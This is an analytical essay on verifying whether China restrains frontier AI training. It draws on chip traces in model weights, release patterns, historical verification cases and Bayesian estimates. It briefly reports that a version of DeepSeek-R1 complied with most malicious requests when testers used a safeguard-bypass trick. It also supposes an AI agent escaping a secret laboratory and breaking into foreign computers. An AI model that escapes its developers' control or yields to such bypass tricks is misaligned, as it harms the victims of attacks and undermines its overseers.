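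The evidence is strongest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DePue ran the recovered seed on a physical B300 and reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights bit for bit. Another 16 rows were very close, and training had partly altered the other eight, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). An H100 reproduced none of them. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values, but the B300 did not. DeepSeek had used the same seed for both models, and changing it by one broke the matches.

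DePue also considered whether the chips could have come from Nvidia's rival AMD. An AMD MI300X has 304 processing units, but it produced the same layouts as Blackwell when he switched on only 148 or 152 of them. He ruled out AMD for V4-Flash because the two makers' chips round some calculations differently. Of 377 surviving values that would differ between the chips, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He could not use this test to rule out AMD for the other five models, but a developer would have had little reason to switch off half of every chip. The United States also restricts exports of these AMD chips, so Chinese developers would have gained access to restricted hardware even if they had used AMD.

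Mahadik (2026) reports in *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that DePue tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their chips, and that its results matched their disclosures every time. This rules out a high error rate but not a modest one, because a method that was wrong 12% of the time would still get 24 in a row right about once in twenty tries. The exact matches on physical chips are more convincing.

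Other researchers have repeated only some of this work. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results. He does not name them, and both companies compete with the Chinese developers. In mid-November the public code lacked data for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro, and no outside group had repeated all the tests on physical chips.

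### What the traces leave open

The method identifies the chips that generated the starting weights. A developer could generate those weights on one machine and train the model on another, although there is usually no reason to. Later models can also inherit traces from earlier ones. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1-Pro by training K3 further, so the six models represent at most five large training runs. Another Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7-Code, has mostly Hopper-era weights and a small part that matches the B200 or B300.

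The weights do not show where the chips were or who owned them. Other evidence suggests more than one route to the chips. In December 2025 The Information reported that smugglers had taken apart servers in foreign data centres and shipped them to China for DeepSeek (Bloomberg, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says*, 2025). Two months later, an American official said DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips that were probably in Inner Mongolia (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). In July the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and used more of them in Thailand.

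Smuggling chips and renting them abroad both count as evidence against restraint by the developers, who went to some trouble to get better chips. Officials in Inner Mongolia could have shut down a large cluster of smuggled chips, so its survival would suggest that they tolerated it. Chips rented in Thailand are weaker evidence of what Beijing wants.

DePue's estimates of how many chips the developers used are much less certain than his identification of the chip type. Fakti.bg reports estimates of about 4,500 Blackwell chips for Kimi K3, 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 12,000 for the five runs together. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, his central estimate is 1,000 to 1,500 chips running for six to eight weeks, but his full range is 250 to 4,500. He had to assume a level of chip efficiency, and that the same chips generated the starting weights and did the training. According to The Vanguard, the researchers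 are not confident in these numbers.

Even so, the estimates fit ChinaTalk's view that training takes only a small share of China's compute. If each Blackwell chip is worth about 2.5 H100s, 12,000 of them equal about 30,000 H100s. The estimates cover only the final training runs, and developers also need chips for experiments and serving customers.

Now that developers know about the method, they can easily defeat it by generating the starting weights on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips, or by overwriting the unused weights before release. The absence of traces in future models will therefore be weak evidence. In February the American official predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of the chips it had used. DeepSeek released V4 in April with the traces intact, so it probably did not know they were there. DePue found no such pattern in the later DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.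 Its absence could be deliberate or could result from an ordinary change in software.

A Hopper match is also hard to interpret because the H100, H200 and H800 share a pattern, and American rules have treated them differently. The latest models that DePue checked from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper, but this doesn't mean that these companies wanted less compute. Alibaba, for one, asked for far more chips than the US government allowed.

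Developers' disclosures fill few of the gaps. In May 2026, Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform, where developers from many countries publish weights. For more than 40% of the models, no public information indicated which chips were used for training. Developers omit this information too often for an omission to suggest a secret programme, and a Chinese developer with restricted chips has a legal reason to omit it. Zhipu was the only leading developer whose published documents mentioned training on Huawei's Ascend chips.

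Job advertisements sometimes reveal which chips a company used. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) cites one in which Zhipu says it trained an image model entirely on domestic chips. Epoch's best guess is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run finished models but rarely to train large ones from scratch. If so, the leading Chinese models still depend on foreign chips, and foreign restrictions on those chips remain a strong explanation for any slowdown.

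### What each explanation predicts

Anyone can observe release patterns, even for models that leave no usable trace. Different explanations for why a programme looks modest predict different release patterns, although several of these overlap.

| Explanation | Release timing | Gap to American models | Open or closed weights | Published safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Developers delay models that they could finish or release | Widens once a cap takes effect | Closed at home as well as abroad | Results that stop or delay a release |
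| Incapacity | Failed runs and missed dates, even with enough chips | Wide, and slow to close when supply improves | No clear prediction | Few, for lack of specialists |
| Foreign denial | Delays after new controls, worst at firms that depend on foreign chips | Follows the supply of chips | Open, so that others can run the models | No clear prediction |
| Industrial policy | Delays while firms switch to domestic chips | Widens during the switch, then may narrow | Closed to foreigners, available at home | No clear prediction |
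| Different priorities | Few flagships, many specialised products | Wide in general ability, narrow in favoured fields | No clear prediction | Mostly for the favoured products |
| Concealment | The best models never appear | Looks wider than it is | Closed, or open only for weaker models | None for the best models |

### The gap to American models

In early 2026 Epoch AI estimated, from an index that combines many benchmarks, that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Individual benchmarks can make the gap look smaller. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, beat Claude 4 Opus, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, on tests of science knowledge, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. An index is a better guide because a developer cannot pick the one test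 on which its model does best.

A roughly constant lag is evidence against a cap on capability. If Beijing had frozen its developers at their January 2026 level while American models kept improving, the lag would now be almost a year longer. Chinese models have also kept growing. Kimi K3 has almost three times as many parameters as K2.

A steady lag is harder to tell apart from a policy of following closely behind the United States. A cautious government might let American companies run into the dangers of each new generation of models first. But a country that was short of chips and learning from American models would also follow at a distance. Some Chinese developers do learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. In September 2026 Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked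 to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Moonshot has said that the gains in its K3 model came from changes to the model's architecture. If distillation explains much of the progress, Chinese developers may be further behind in what they could build alone than their models' scores suggest, but they are plainly not trying to stay behind.

### Open weights and closed weights

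Publishing weights is close to irreversible because nobody can recall downloaded copies. A government that feared uncontrolled AI would have more reason to stop an open release than a chatbot, which its owner can switch off. Yet Moonshot published K3's weights, and Chinese state media celebrated the release. This is good evidence that China is not holding back model releases, at least up to K3's level of capability.

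Mint suggests a less obvious reason for China's many open releases. A developer without enough chips to serve its customers can publish a model and let foreign companies with plenty of chips run it. If that is right, Chinese developers release models openly partly because other countries deny them chips, and they might close their models once they have enough chips to sell access themselves. An outsider could then mistake the effect of a better chip supply for new caution about AI.

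By September 2025, Alibaba was keeping the weights of its flagship model, Qwen3-Max, private while still publishing smaller models. This was ten months before reports that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. Commercial motives are enough to explain the decision, since Alibaba sold access to Qwen3-Max to anyone who would pay. Restraint would be a better explanation if a company gave up revenue by withdrawing a model from both Chinese and foreign customers. If companies generally stopped releasing weights, that would also end checkpoint forensics, which requires them.

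### Published safety tests

A safety test is evidence of restraint if its result can change what a developer does. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for almost nine months because it feared misuse, and outsiders could see both the decision and the reason. DeepSeek published safety tests of R1 in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after releasing the weights. It may have run some of the tests before the release, but the paper gives no sign that any of them delayed it.

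That same month, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a version of R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around a model's safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The center belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls, so it is not neutral. But the weights are public, so anyone can repeat the test. A developer holding back for fear of misuse would be unlikely to give such a model away.

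Weak safety testing also occurs outside authoritarian states. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, graded eight developers on their safety practices. Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba received grades of around D, as did the American companies xAI and Meta. The mandatory tests for Chinese chatbots do not make up for weak safety testing by their developers, because they mostly concern what a model may say.

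### The delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

Release dates are noisy evidence because software is often late, but reports in November 2026 gave unusual detail about two Chinese developers. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, cited a person familiar with the matter as saying that American limits on rented compute could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

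The chip rule is unlikely to have caused GLM-5.5's delay so far. It took effect only on 19 November, the same month the model was due, and existing suppliers still had time to get a licence, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A person familiar with the model attributed the delay partly to American companies getting better at blocking distillation.

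Moonshot was not late. It released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so at that pace its next major release would be due in January 2027. K4 could slip to mid-2027, according to the forecast, but that would put it about a year after K3, the same gap as between K2 and K3. K4 would be late only if Moonshot would otherwise have released it in January, rather than an interim version.

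The companies' next steps are more informative than the dates. Moonshot has looked for compute to rent in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026) adds that when OpenAI and Anthropic made distillation harder, Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta. It also reports that Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The search in Europe shows that Moonshot was not trying to use less compute, though an outsider who knew only about the Indonesian deal might have taken it for restraint.

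All this fits foreign denial much better than restraint. But the people who spoke to Reuters were anonymous, and blaming Washington is easier than admitting that a training run went badly. Kyle Chan, the China scholar, told VOA that safeguards against distillation should mainly slow interim releases, because developers use other models' answers to refine a model they have already built. Chip limits should mainly slow flagship models, which need the most compute. GLM-5.5 is a flagship, so the safeguards may not be the only reason it is late.

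Comparing companies during 2027 should help separate the causes. Paul Triolo, the technology policy analyst, says Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips abroad, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems on its chips. If the rule is slowing Chinese AI, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind first. If all four slow down equally, the cause is more likely to be inside China, such as an official instruction or trouble with domestic chips.

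In July 2025, Mint relayed a report that DeepSeek had delayed a model because it lacked the chips to serve users properly. Weeks later, Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) gave another reason, that DeepSeek had failed to train the model on Huawei chips, which government officials had encouraged it to use. On that account, Chinese policy slowed a leading developer because officials wanted to help Huawei, not because they feared what DeepSeek would build.

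### Models that nobody releases

Comparisons of released models leave out the ones that developers keep private, including some that they will release later. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. A Chinese laboratory that kept each model for seven months before releasing it would look the same from outside as one that was seven months behind. DeepSeek appears to have waited less time. In February 2026, the American official described its new model as already trained, and V4 appeared in April.

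A model that a state never meant to release would be harder to notice. DePue roughly estimates that Kimi K3 took 4,500 Blackwell chips. These would need about 10 megawatts at the efficiency assumed earlier for Nvidia's latest chips, which is one-seventeenth of the computing load at Huawei's Horinger site. That would fit inside an ordinary data centre, so outsiders relying on satellites alone would be unlikely to detect a secret model at K3's level. A secret model well ahead of the American frontier would probably need many times more chips, along with researchers whose absence from conferences and journals might attract attention, as physicists' silence did during the Second World War.

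Companies that depend on revenue from their models are less likely to keep their best ones secret for long. Moonshot sells subscriptions and competes for users, so hiding its best model would cost it money it needs for chips. Alibaba and ByteDance could hold a model back for longer because they have other businesses, and so could a state laboratory, because it has no customers to lose.

State purchasing requests can also provide evidence about hidden models. PLA units have repeatedly asked suppliers for tools based on DeepSeek, and one laboratory planned to use DeepSeek and Alibaba models far smaller than those companies' flagships. If the armed forces had a much better model of their own, fewer units should need to ask for these. The requests are therefore modest evidence against a secret model in wide military use, but they don't rule out one reserved for a few classified projects, because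 other units would still make the same requests.

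## Past cases in which outsiders tested a claim of restraint

Governments have denied having secret programmes, and in some cases historians now know whether outsiders were right to believe them. Of the four denials below, two were false and two were true. The evidence that settled them included a rocket on its launch pad and slides from an autopsy.

### The Soviet Moon programme

In July 1963 a senior Soviet scientist told the British astronomer Bernard Lovell that Moscow had no programme to land people on the Moon. Soviet spokesmen repeated the denial after the American landing in July 1969. They said their country had always preferred robot probes, which were cheaper and risked no lives.

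Day writes in *Webb's Giant* that the 1963 denial was accurate when the scientist made it. Sayre Stevens, a CIA analyst, reviewed the available intelligence and found no sign of a lunar programme, though Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Secret at Complex J* reports that the agency considered his review inconclusive. In 1964 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered a moon landing for 1968, so the denial was no longer accurate.

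American satellites began photographing a large construction site at the Soviet launch range in Kazakhstan in the spring of 1963. Over the next few years they recorded dormitories, concrete plants, an assembly building and two launch pads. In December 1967 they photographed the rocket itself, the N1, which was about as big as the American Saturn V. Satellites supplied nearly all the evidence, according to The Space Review's *Big little rocket*.

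In late 1967 the CIA still could not tell from the photographs whether the rocket would carry a lunar mission or a large space station. Long pauses in construction also puzzled analysts, who expected a country behind in a race to hurry. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Yes, There Was a Moon Race* (1990) describes how the Soviet press later explained much of the delay. Two rival designers, Sergei Korolev and Vladimir Chelomey, had fought for control of the programme, and the Kremlin did not give final approval until February 1967. An outsider could have mistaken this disorganisation for a lack of interest.

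By June 1969 American intelligence agencies had concluded that the Soviet Union was trying to land people on the Moon and would probably not succeed before 1972. They saw no evidence of major technical trouble. The first N1, the Soviet Moon rocket, had already failed in flight that February, but The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 4)* recounts that the CIA missed it. The agency detected the second failure, on 3 July, because the rocket wrecked its launch pad and a satellite photographed the damage a month later.

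The American public came to the opposite conclusion. James Webb, who ran NASA, told Congress about the giant rocket, but the photographs were secret. As Day recounts in The Space Review, reporters called the rocket "Webb's Giant" and wondered whether it existed. In 1974 the CBS correspondent Walter Cronkite told viewers that the Russians "were never in the race at all". In *The Moon Race Cover-Up* (Reason, 1979), the space writer James Oberg argued that the Soviet denial succeeded because it suited people of all political views. Critics on the left thought the Apollo programme was a waste of money, and many conservatives thought Soviet engineers could not build a moonship.

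Oberg inferred most of the truth from public evidence, without access to secret photographs. Cosmonauts had practised landing helicopters, which American astronauts did only to prepare for landing on the Moon. Soviet crews had also rehearsed docking in an order that made no sense for visiting a space station. In 1989 scientists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology saw and photographed an unused Soviet lunar lander in Moscow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Raced to Land on Moon, Photos Reveal*.

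### Soviet biological weapons

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans making such weapons but allows research on defending against them. It claimed to comply, and the treaty provided no inspectors to check. Around the same time, the Soviet Union began a large new weapons programme based on genetic engineering.

Outsiders could see very little of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, which worked under the cover of civilian bodies such as the health ministry and a pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that, because the work was illegal, the government classified it even more strictly than nuclear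 weapons.

An accident exposed part of the programme. In April and May 1979, at least 68 people died of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. That October, a Russian-language newspaper in West Germany reported a germ accident. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19. The United States had held this evidence for months, but nobody had known to look for it.

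The US government concluded that the military site had released anthrax into the air. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to review the evidence. He doubted the US conclusion because most of the reports were second-hand, an American professor who had been living in the city had noticed nothing unusual, and anthrax occurred naturally in the area. In 1989 Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

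Later that year a scientist from the programme, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, defected to the United States in 1992. That February the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to President George H. W. Bush that the outbreak had come from a weapons facility. Meselson then led a team to the city, where autopsy slides showed that victims had inhaled the bacteria. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) reported that most of them had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military site.

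Even this did not establish that the site made weapons. Meselson estimated that less than a gram of anthrax had escaped, which was small enough to have come from permitted defensive research. American weapons experts thought it must have been pounds. Alibek, who had inside knowledge, said the site had produced anthrax on an industrial scale. After Vladimir Putin took office, Russia withdrew Yeltsin's admission and again claimed that the work had been purely defensive.

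The Soviet Union had itself refused to believe a true claim of restraint. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and journalists from several countries watched as the United States destroyed its stocks. In August 1972 Soviet officials toured former weapons laboratories, but the health minister complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas reports that the KGB kept telling Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme continued in secret. The United States may have contributed to this disbelief. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes an American deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied that a hidden programme existed.

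Some Soviet officials also had a financial reason to remain unconvinced, however much access the Americans gave. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers must have known that the American programme had ended, but generals and scientists who wanted money for a Soviet one benefited from the belief that it continued.

### The halt in Soviet nuclear tests

In August 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the halt several times, until February 1987.

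Other countries could listen for underground explosions with distant seismometers. But these could not always distinguish a small test from an earthquake, and a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. As a remedy, the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov said in October 1985 that foreigners could place seismometers around the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, according to an account by Thomas Cochran and colleagues. Cochran was a physicist who worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group.

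The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences on 28 May 1986. It provided for three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site, according to the NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). Thomas Cochran of the NRDC told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that the instruments would pick up any secret test.

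The American scientists did not start installing the Soviet stations until July 1986, so they could check only about the last seven months of the nearly nineteen-month halt. The stations also surrounded only one of the two Soviet test sites. For the earlier months and the other site, outsiders depended on distant instruments. The claim turned out to be true. The full list of Soviet tests that Russia published in 1996 shows none between late July 1985 and late February 1987.

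The United States did not join the halt and carried out more than 20 tests while it lasted. Much of the American argument was about whether anyone could verify a permanent ban. Van der Vink and Paine write that opponents of a ban misrepresented the uncertainties in seismic monitoring and then called them a fatal flaw. Some of the uncertainties were real, but the opponents also wanted to keep testing, and better monitoring could not change that.

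Velikhov's offer constrained the Soviet government, since the stations would probably have detected a secret test nearby. But the instruments could not show why the government had stopped testing or when it would resume. Access was also easiest to get while the government was not testing. In July 1986 it had not decided whether the Americans could keep measuring if it resumed, and Cochran suspected that it did not want them to measure its bombs precisely.

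### Iraq's missing weapons

In December 2002 Iraq told the United Nations that it had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Inspectors had just returned after four years away. They visited hundreds of sites before the American-led invasion of March 2003 and found no stockpiles.

The American and British governments still concluded that Iraq was hiding weapons. They had some reason for suspicion, because Iraq had lied before about a large secret nuclear programme, which inspectors uncovered in 1991. International inspections at the time concentrated on sites that governments declared, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) notes that those inspections repeatedly failed to find undeclared sites. After the invasion, the CIA-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and concluded that Iraq had no stocks of banned weapons in 2003, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A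 final take on Iraqi WMD*.

Iraq's claim was true but looked false because its ruler, Saddam Hussein, feared his enemies. He believed that chemical weapons had saved the country from defeat by Iran in the 1980s. According to the Arms Control Association, the head of the survey group, Charles Duelfer, also testified that Hussein thought chemical and biological weapons had deterred the United States from overthrowing him after the 1991 Gulf War. Hussein therefore had a reason to leave some doubt about whether Iraq still had them. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, reports that he meant the ambiguity mainly for Iran, and that many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether Iraq had the weapons.

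Iraq had destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 without inspectors present and kept poor records, so it later struggled to prove they were gone. Iraqi security services also concealed documents and kept outsiders away from sensitive sites, partly to protect Saddam Hussein. Foreign analysts took this for an effort to hide weapons. In a 2006 review, which the National Security Archive (2012) obtained, the CIA blamed its analysts for not looking at such behaviour "through an Iraqi prism".

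An example shows how much this mistake could matter. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50% probability that Iraq has weapons, and expects it to be evasive 80% of the time if it has them and 20% if it doesn't. Evasive behaviour then has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the probability of weapons to 80%. But if Hussein's fear of Iran and of assassination would have made an unarmed Iraq evasive 70% of the time, the ratio is only about 1.1 and the probability rises to just 53%.

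Iraq's claim that it had no banned weapons was true, but foreign pressure explains their absence better than a decision to do without them, so this was not restraint in the sense used in this debate. According to the British Iraq Inquiry, the survey group found that Hussein wanted to end international sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild the weapons later.

### An inference from missing papers

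Outsiders have also detected a secret programme by noticing what scientists had stopped publishing. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves, and published a note about it in an American journal. Early in 1942 Flerov, by then in the air force, went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and saw that the leading American researchers had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

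Flerov concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Joseph Stalin to urge a Soviet effort. He was right about the Americans, who had been withholding papers on fission since 1940. The silence was strong evidence because fission had been the most exciting subject in physics and many of its best-known researchers went quiet at about the same time. It was not conclusive, since many physicists had moved to radar. Soviet spies had reported on British bomb research months earlier, so it is unclear how much the letter influenced Stalin.

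Missing papers would be weaker evidence of a secret AI programme, because companies now withhold their methods to protect their business. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, for example, did not give the model's size. An analyst could learn more from tracking individual researchers. If dozens of specialists left Chinese companies and universities within a few months and did not reappear at foreign ones or at start-ups, a secret project would be a likely explanation.

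### What settled each case

| Case | Claim | True or false | Did outsiders believe it? | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon programme | The Soviet Union had never tried to land people on the Moon | False | Much of the Western public did; the CIA did not | A large visible rocket, then Soviet disclosures |
| Biological weapons | The Soviet Union was obeying the 1972 ban | False | Washington did not after 1979; some scientists accepted the Soviet account of the outbreak | An accident, then insiders, then access to the city |
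| Nuclear test halt | The Soviet Union had stopped testing | True | Mostly, though Washington dismissed its value | Distant seismometers, then access for foreign scientists |
| Iraq | Iraq had no banned weapons | True | The American and British governments did not | Unrestricted access after the invasion |

A single photograph of the N1 was enough to disprove the claim that the Soviet Union had no such rocket, but inspectors could not prove that Iraq had no weapons, however many empty buildings they searched. The strength of the evidence from an unsuccessful search depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that the search would find something that was there. If instruments would detect a secret nuclear test 95% of the time, finding nothing is 20 times as likely when there was no test as when there was one. If inspectors would find a hidden stock of nerve gas only half the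 time, that ratio falls to two. Seismometers could monitor for explosions all the time, while Iraqi officials could in principle have moved weapons from one building to another.

The people making a claim may also not know whether it is true. Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the 1979 outbreak and believed that the KGB and the army had lied to him about it. A Chinese official could likewise be sincere but wrong about what a military laboratory or a private company was training.

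### How far the comparison with AI goes

A large training cluster is a bit like the Soviet N1 moon rocket, in that satellites can often find it without showing what it is for. But almost six years passed between the first construction work and the first N1 flight, which gave analysts time to work out what they were seeing. A company that already has chips can finish a large training run in a few months. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), the Canadian AI researcher Mark Daley writes that finding a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model gives other countries information but no warning.

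AI research is more like the biological programme. Daley notes that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. AI chips are just as versatile. The research can also require few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to devise about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a state that wanted a frontier model would eventually need a lot of chips.

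Insiders may reveal more about AI than they did about biological weapons. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, consider human sources the surest way to find hidden nuclear weapons or material, and note that even Iraq and North Korea had high-level defectors. The Soviet programme kept its scientists in closed institutes, and 17 years passed between the treaty and Pasechnik's defection. Most AI is built by companies, whose engineers change jobs, meet customers and talk to former colleagues. Scher estimates that only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI, so a secret project would have to recruit from a fairly small group. But Scher also expects AI systems to take over much of the research, which would leave fewer people who could reveal such a project.

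An accident could expose an AI programme too. If an AI agent escaped from a secret laboratory and broke into foreign computers, the victims would have their own records of the attack. But those records might not identify the laboratory, whereas investigators at Sverdlovsk could trace the anthrax to its source because the wind had blown in one direction. The records would also give little indication of how many chips the laboratory had.

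### Why famous cases mislead

People remember cases like these because something went wrong or the truth was surprising, so the cases are a poor guide to how often outsiders are right. The researcher Alex Bollfrass compared Cold War intelligence estimates of nuclear programmes with what later became known. Bollfrass reports in Good Authority that American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while East and West German estimates were wrong about half the time. These rates may overstate the agencies' skill if many of the estimates concerned countries that plainly had no weapons programme. Bollfrass could also check estimates only against programmes that have since come to light, so a government that hid its programme perfectly would count as having had none.

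Since the 1960s, according to Bollfrass, agencies have underestimated nuclear programmes ten times as often as they have overestimated them, so Iraq is a misleading guide to the usual mistake. They did worst with large, complex programmes and with those that relied heavily on imports, even though foreign purchases ought to be easier to track. China's AI industry is large, complex and dependent on foreign chips. If AI follows the same pattern, outsiders are more likely to underestimate Chinese activity than to overestimate it.

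## Combining the evidence, and what inspection would add

Most of the evidence about Chinese frontier training fits more than one explanation, so an analyst has to weigh all of it together. As in the earlier example of a country that refused foreign chips, the analyst estimates how probable each observation would be under each explanation, then multiplies the estimates.

### Four explanations compared

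China's best public models trail American ones. The main possible explanations are restraint, foreign denial of chips, industrial policy that protects Chinese chipmakers, and concealment of better models. Suppose an analyst starts by giving each a probability of 25%. The percentages in the table are illustrative judgments, not measurements.

| Observation | Restraint | Foreign denial | Industrial policy | Concealment |
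|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies request several times more foreign chips than Washington allows | 20% | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| Beijing freezes H200 purchases, then relents within months | 20% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| New Chinese models carry traces of restricted chips | 10% | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Chinese models stay about seven months behind American ones | 30% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Beijing passes up a chance to say that it is holding back | 50% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
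| All five multiplied together | 0.06% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Probability after all five | 1% | 54% | 32% | 13% |

The last row comes from dividing each product by the sum of the four, which is about 4.8%.

The figures for the H200 freeze build on the earlier example, in which a refusal of foreign chips was 60% likely under restraint and 50% likely under industrial policy. If a government that was holding back would relent after a third of refusals, and one protecting its chipmakers after 80%, a refusal followed by relenting is 20% likely under restraint and 40% likely under industrial policy. The chip requests are 20% likely under restraint because a cautious government might not have told its companies to stop asking. Beijing's silence is only 50% likely under concealment because a government with a secret programme would have liked others to think it was holding back.

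Foreign denial and industrial policy can operate at the same time, so the split between them is only a rough guide to which matters more. The table also leaves out incapacity and different priorities, and including them would lower all four probabilities.

### Evidence that overlaps

Multiplying is valid only if the observations are independent under each explanation. Three of them are not, because the chip requests, the traces of restricted chips and the steady lag could all result from developers wanting as much compute as they can get. If Beijing favoured restraint but had not imposed it on its companies, outsiders would probably see all three.

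If the analyst keeps the chip requests but drops the traces and the lag, restraint comes out at 8% instead of 1%, foreign denial at 29%, industrial policy at 51% and concealment at 12%. Dropping both the traces and the lag goes too far, because a developer can want more chips without breaking rules to get them. With these numbers, a fair figure for restraint is between 1% and 8%. The evidence does not settle whether foreign denial or industrial policy matters more, because their order depends on how the analyst handles the overlap.

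News coverage creates the same problem, because many outlets reported DePue's single study of chip traces. An analyst who initially thought restraint and foreign denial equally likely would put restraint at 14% after counting the study once, but at 3% after mistaking two reports of it for separate findings. Epoch AI based part of its smuggling estimate on an earlier one from the think tank CNAS, so the two estimates are only partly independent. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that bans on chip shipments, not money, are the company's problem, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*. This statement supports foreign denial, but it adds little for anyone who already knows how many chips Chinese companies have requested.

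The result also depends on what the analyst believed at the start. In this table, the other three explanations share the remaining probability equally.

| Starting probability of restraint | After counting all five observations as independent | After dropping the two that overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 3% |
| 25% | 1% | 8% |
| 50% | 4% | 21% |
| 80% | 13% | 51% |

Someone who began at 80%, perhaps because they found Tegmark's argument convincing, could therefore still think restraint slightly more likely than not. A single clear observation could also outweigh much of this evidence. Huawei's output is rising, but if Beijing ordered its chipmakers to produce fewer AI chips, and such an order was ten times as likely under restraint as under any of the alternatives, the 8% would rise to about 47%.

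### When a search finds nothing

The probability of concealment stays at 12% or 13% however the analyst treats the overlap. A state with a secret programme would still want foreign chips, and could still let its companies release ordinary models. The main evidence against a secret programme is that outsiders have not publicly identified one. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely they would have been to detect it.

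If *p* is the probability of a hidden programme before the search and *d* is the detection probability, the probability after finding nothing is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Suppose 20 of every 100 countries in a similar position had a hidden programme, and searchers would find 70% of them. They would find 14 and miss six, so six of the 86 countries where they found nothing, or 7%, would have a programme. If searchers would find only 30%, they would miss 14, and 15% of the 94 countries where they found nothing would have a programme.

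| Probability before the search | After finding nothing, *d* = 30% | After finding nothing, *d* = 70% | After finding nothing, *d* = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 15% | 7% | 1% |
| 50% | 41% | 23% | 5% |

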